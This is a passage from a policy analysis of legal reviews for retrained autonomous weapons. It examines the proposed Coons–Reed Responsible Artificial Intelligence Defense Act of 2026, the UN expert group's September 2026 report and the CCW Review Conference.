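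An inspector with a security clearance who reports to a parliamentary committee could check a weapons program's files without the files leaving the government. This would mostly answer the objection that weapons programs can't open their files as medical companies do. Türkiye insisted at the talks that nothing in the group's report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to another United Nations transcript. Other states would still have to take the inspector's results on trust, but the inspector could find many problems that nobody currently looks for.

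Another reply comes from Article 36, which campaigns for stricter rules on the weapons themselves. It has argued that national reviews, however well states conduct them, cannot replace international rules on autonomous weapons. A government could carefully review every update to a weapon that other states think nobody should have. This is a good reason not to rely on reviews alone, but unreviewed updates are just as dangerous.

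### The Coons and Reed bill

In June 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law. The bill is still a proposal, and its published text leaves the bill number and committee blank. If Congress passed it, the Pentagon could no longer remove these requirements by rewriting its own policy.

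The bill would require an under secretary to verify an autonomous weapon before prototyping or formal development and again before fielding. Each verification would expire after three years, and a weapon in service would then repeat the fielding review "as if it had not been deployed", with an updated legal review. This would also apply to weapons that the Pentagon had exempted under the directive, unless the bill itself exempted them.

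Unlike a trigger, an expiry date leads to a review even if nobody admits that the weapon has changed or notices that it has learned something. Three years is a long time for software, though. An army that retrained its tank weapon every month would have issued 36 new versions by then.

Between reviews, a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon would also count as verified. The bill doesn't define this phrase. A model retrained to recognize tanks covered with tires might qualify because it attacks the same targets in the same places, or it might not because it may make different mistakes. It also isn't clear whether a variant of a verified variant would count. If it would, an army could again change its weapon a great deal in small steps. The bill would be stronger if it required each variant to be compared with the version that officials examined.

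The bill's testing rules for later changes closely follow the directive's, but its waiver is looser because it also covers legal review. The under secretary could temporarily waive the updated legal review required before fielding if the weapon was needed for a "real-world conflict" or a compelling national interest. The bill allows this "for longer than one year". The drafters may have meant "no longer than", but as written the bill sets no maximum. An army could therefore use a retrained weapon throughout a war based only on a preliminary legal review of an earlier design.

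The bill covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, so it could apply to targeting software that only advises people. But it also exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Until the drafters explain how these provisions fit together, it is unclear whether a new model at headquarters would require a review.

Under the bill, Congress would learn somewhat more than it does now. The Pentagon would have to report every year until 2037 on how it was applying the law, although the report wouldn't have to list waivers or modified weapons. The Secretary could exempt certain weapons that operate without continuous human monitoring, but only after notifying the congressional defense committees, any one of which could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. This is the bill's strongest outside check, and Congress could usefully extend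 it to waivers of legal review.

### What the UN talks settled

The UN expert group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026. The Dutch foreign minister said 128 countries had agreed to it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

Some delegations wanted to delete the provision on reviewing modified weapons. One argument was that it repeated the provision on new weapons. Ukraine disagreed, because one provision dealt with developing a weapon and the other with changing an existing one. Spain, Peru and Panama also wanted to keep it. Keeping it seems safer, because without it an army that doesn't regard its retrained weapon as "new" could conclude that no review was necessary.

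The delegates also argued about how large a change had to be to require a review. The December draft called for reviewing modifications with a "significant impact", and a later version used "substantial". The United Kingdom preferred "material", which it considered more familiar to weapons lawyers. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair adopted that word the day before the report was due, saying that "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous. The new wording is closer to Buchan's test, but armies will still disagree about whether three more mistakes on 2,000 images are material.

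The chair's revision was less helpful for checking on states. It cut a provision on internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting violations down to its essentials to avoid interfering in states' internal matters.

It is also unclear which equipment the report covers. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the final one covers weapons and components "operating together". In an article for EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the older wording would have excluded the station. The new wording might include it, in which case Article 36 might require a review of it. The chair maintained that the meaning hadn't changed. Until states agree on what the wording covers, one government could accuse another of skipping a review that the other didn't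 think was required.

The report doesn't create new legal duties. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye, which hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that each state would conduct legal reviews only "in accordance with its own obligations". *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots at the group's March session, had called for turning the text into a binding instrument.

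In November, the states that belong to the underlying weapons convention met for a Review Conference in Geneva. Løvold reports that a clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By the end, the word "negotiate" and the reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had both been dropped. Because decisions require consensus, any state can veto whatever instrument they now draft. For now, a state that has joined the protocol containing Article 36 may be breaking that article if it doesn't review a retrained weapon, but no international body is responsible for checking.
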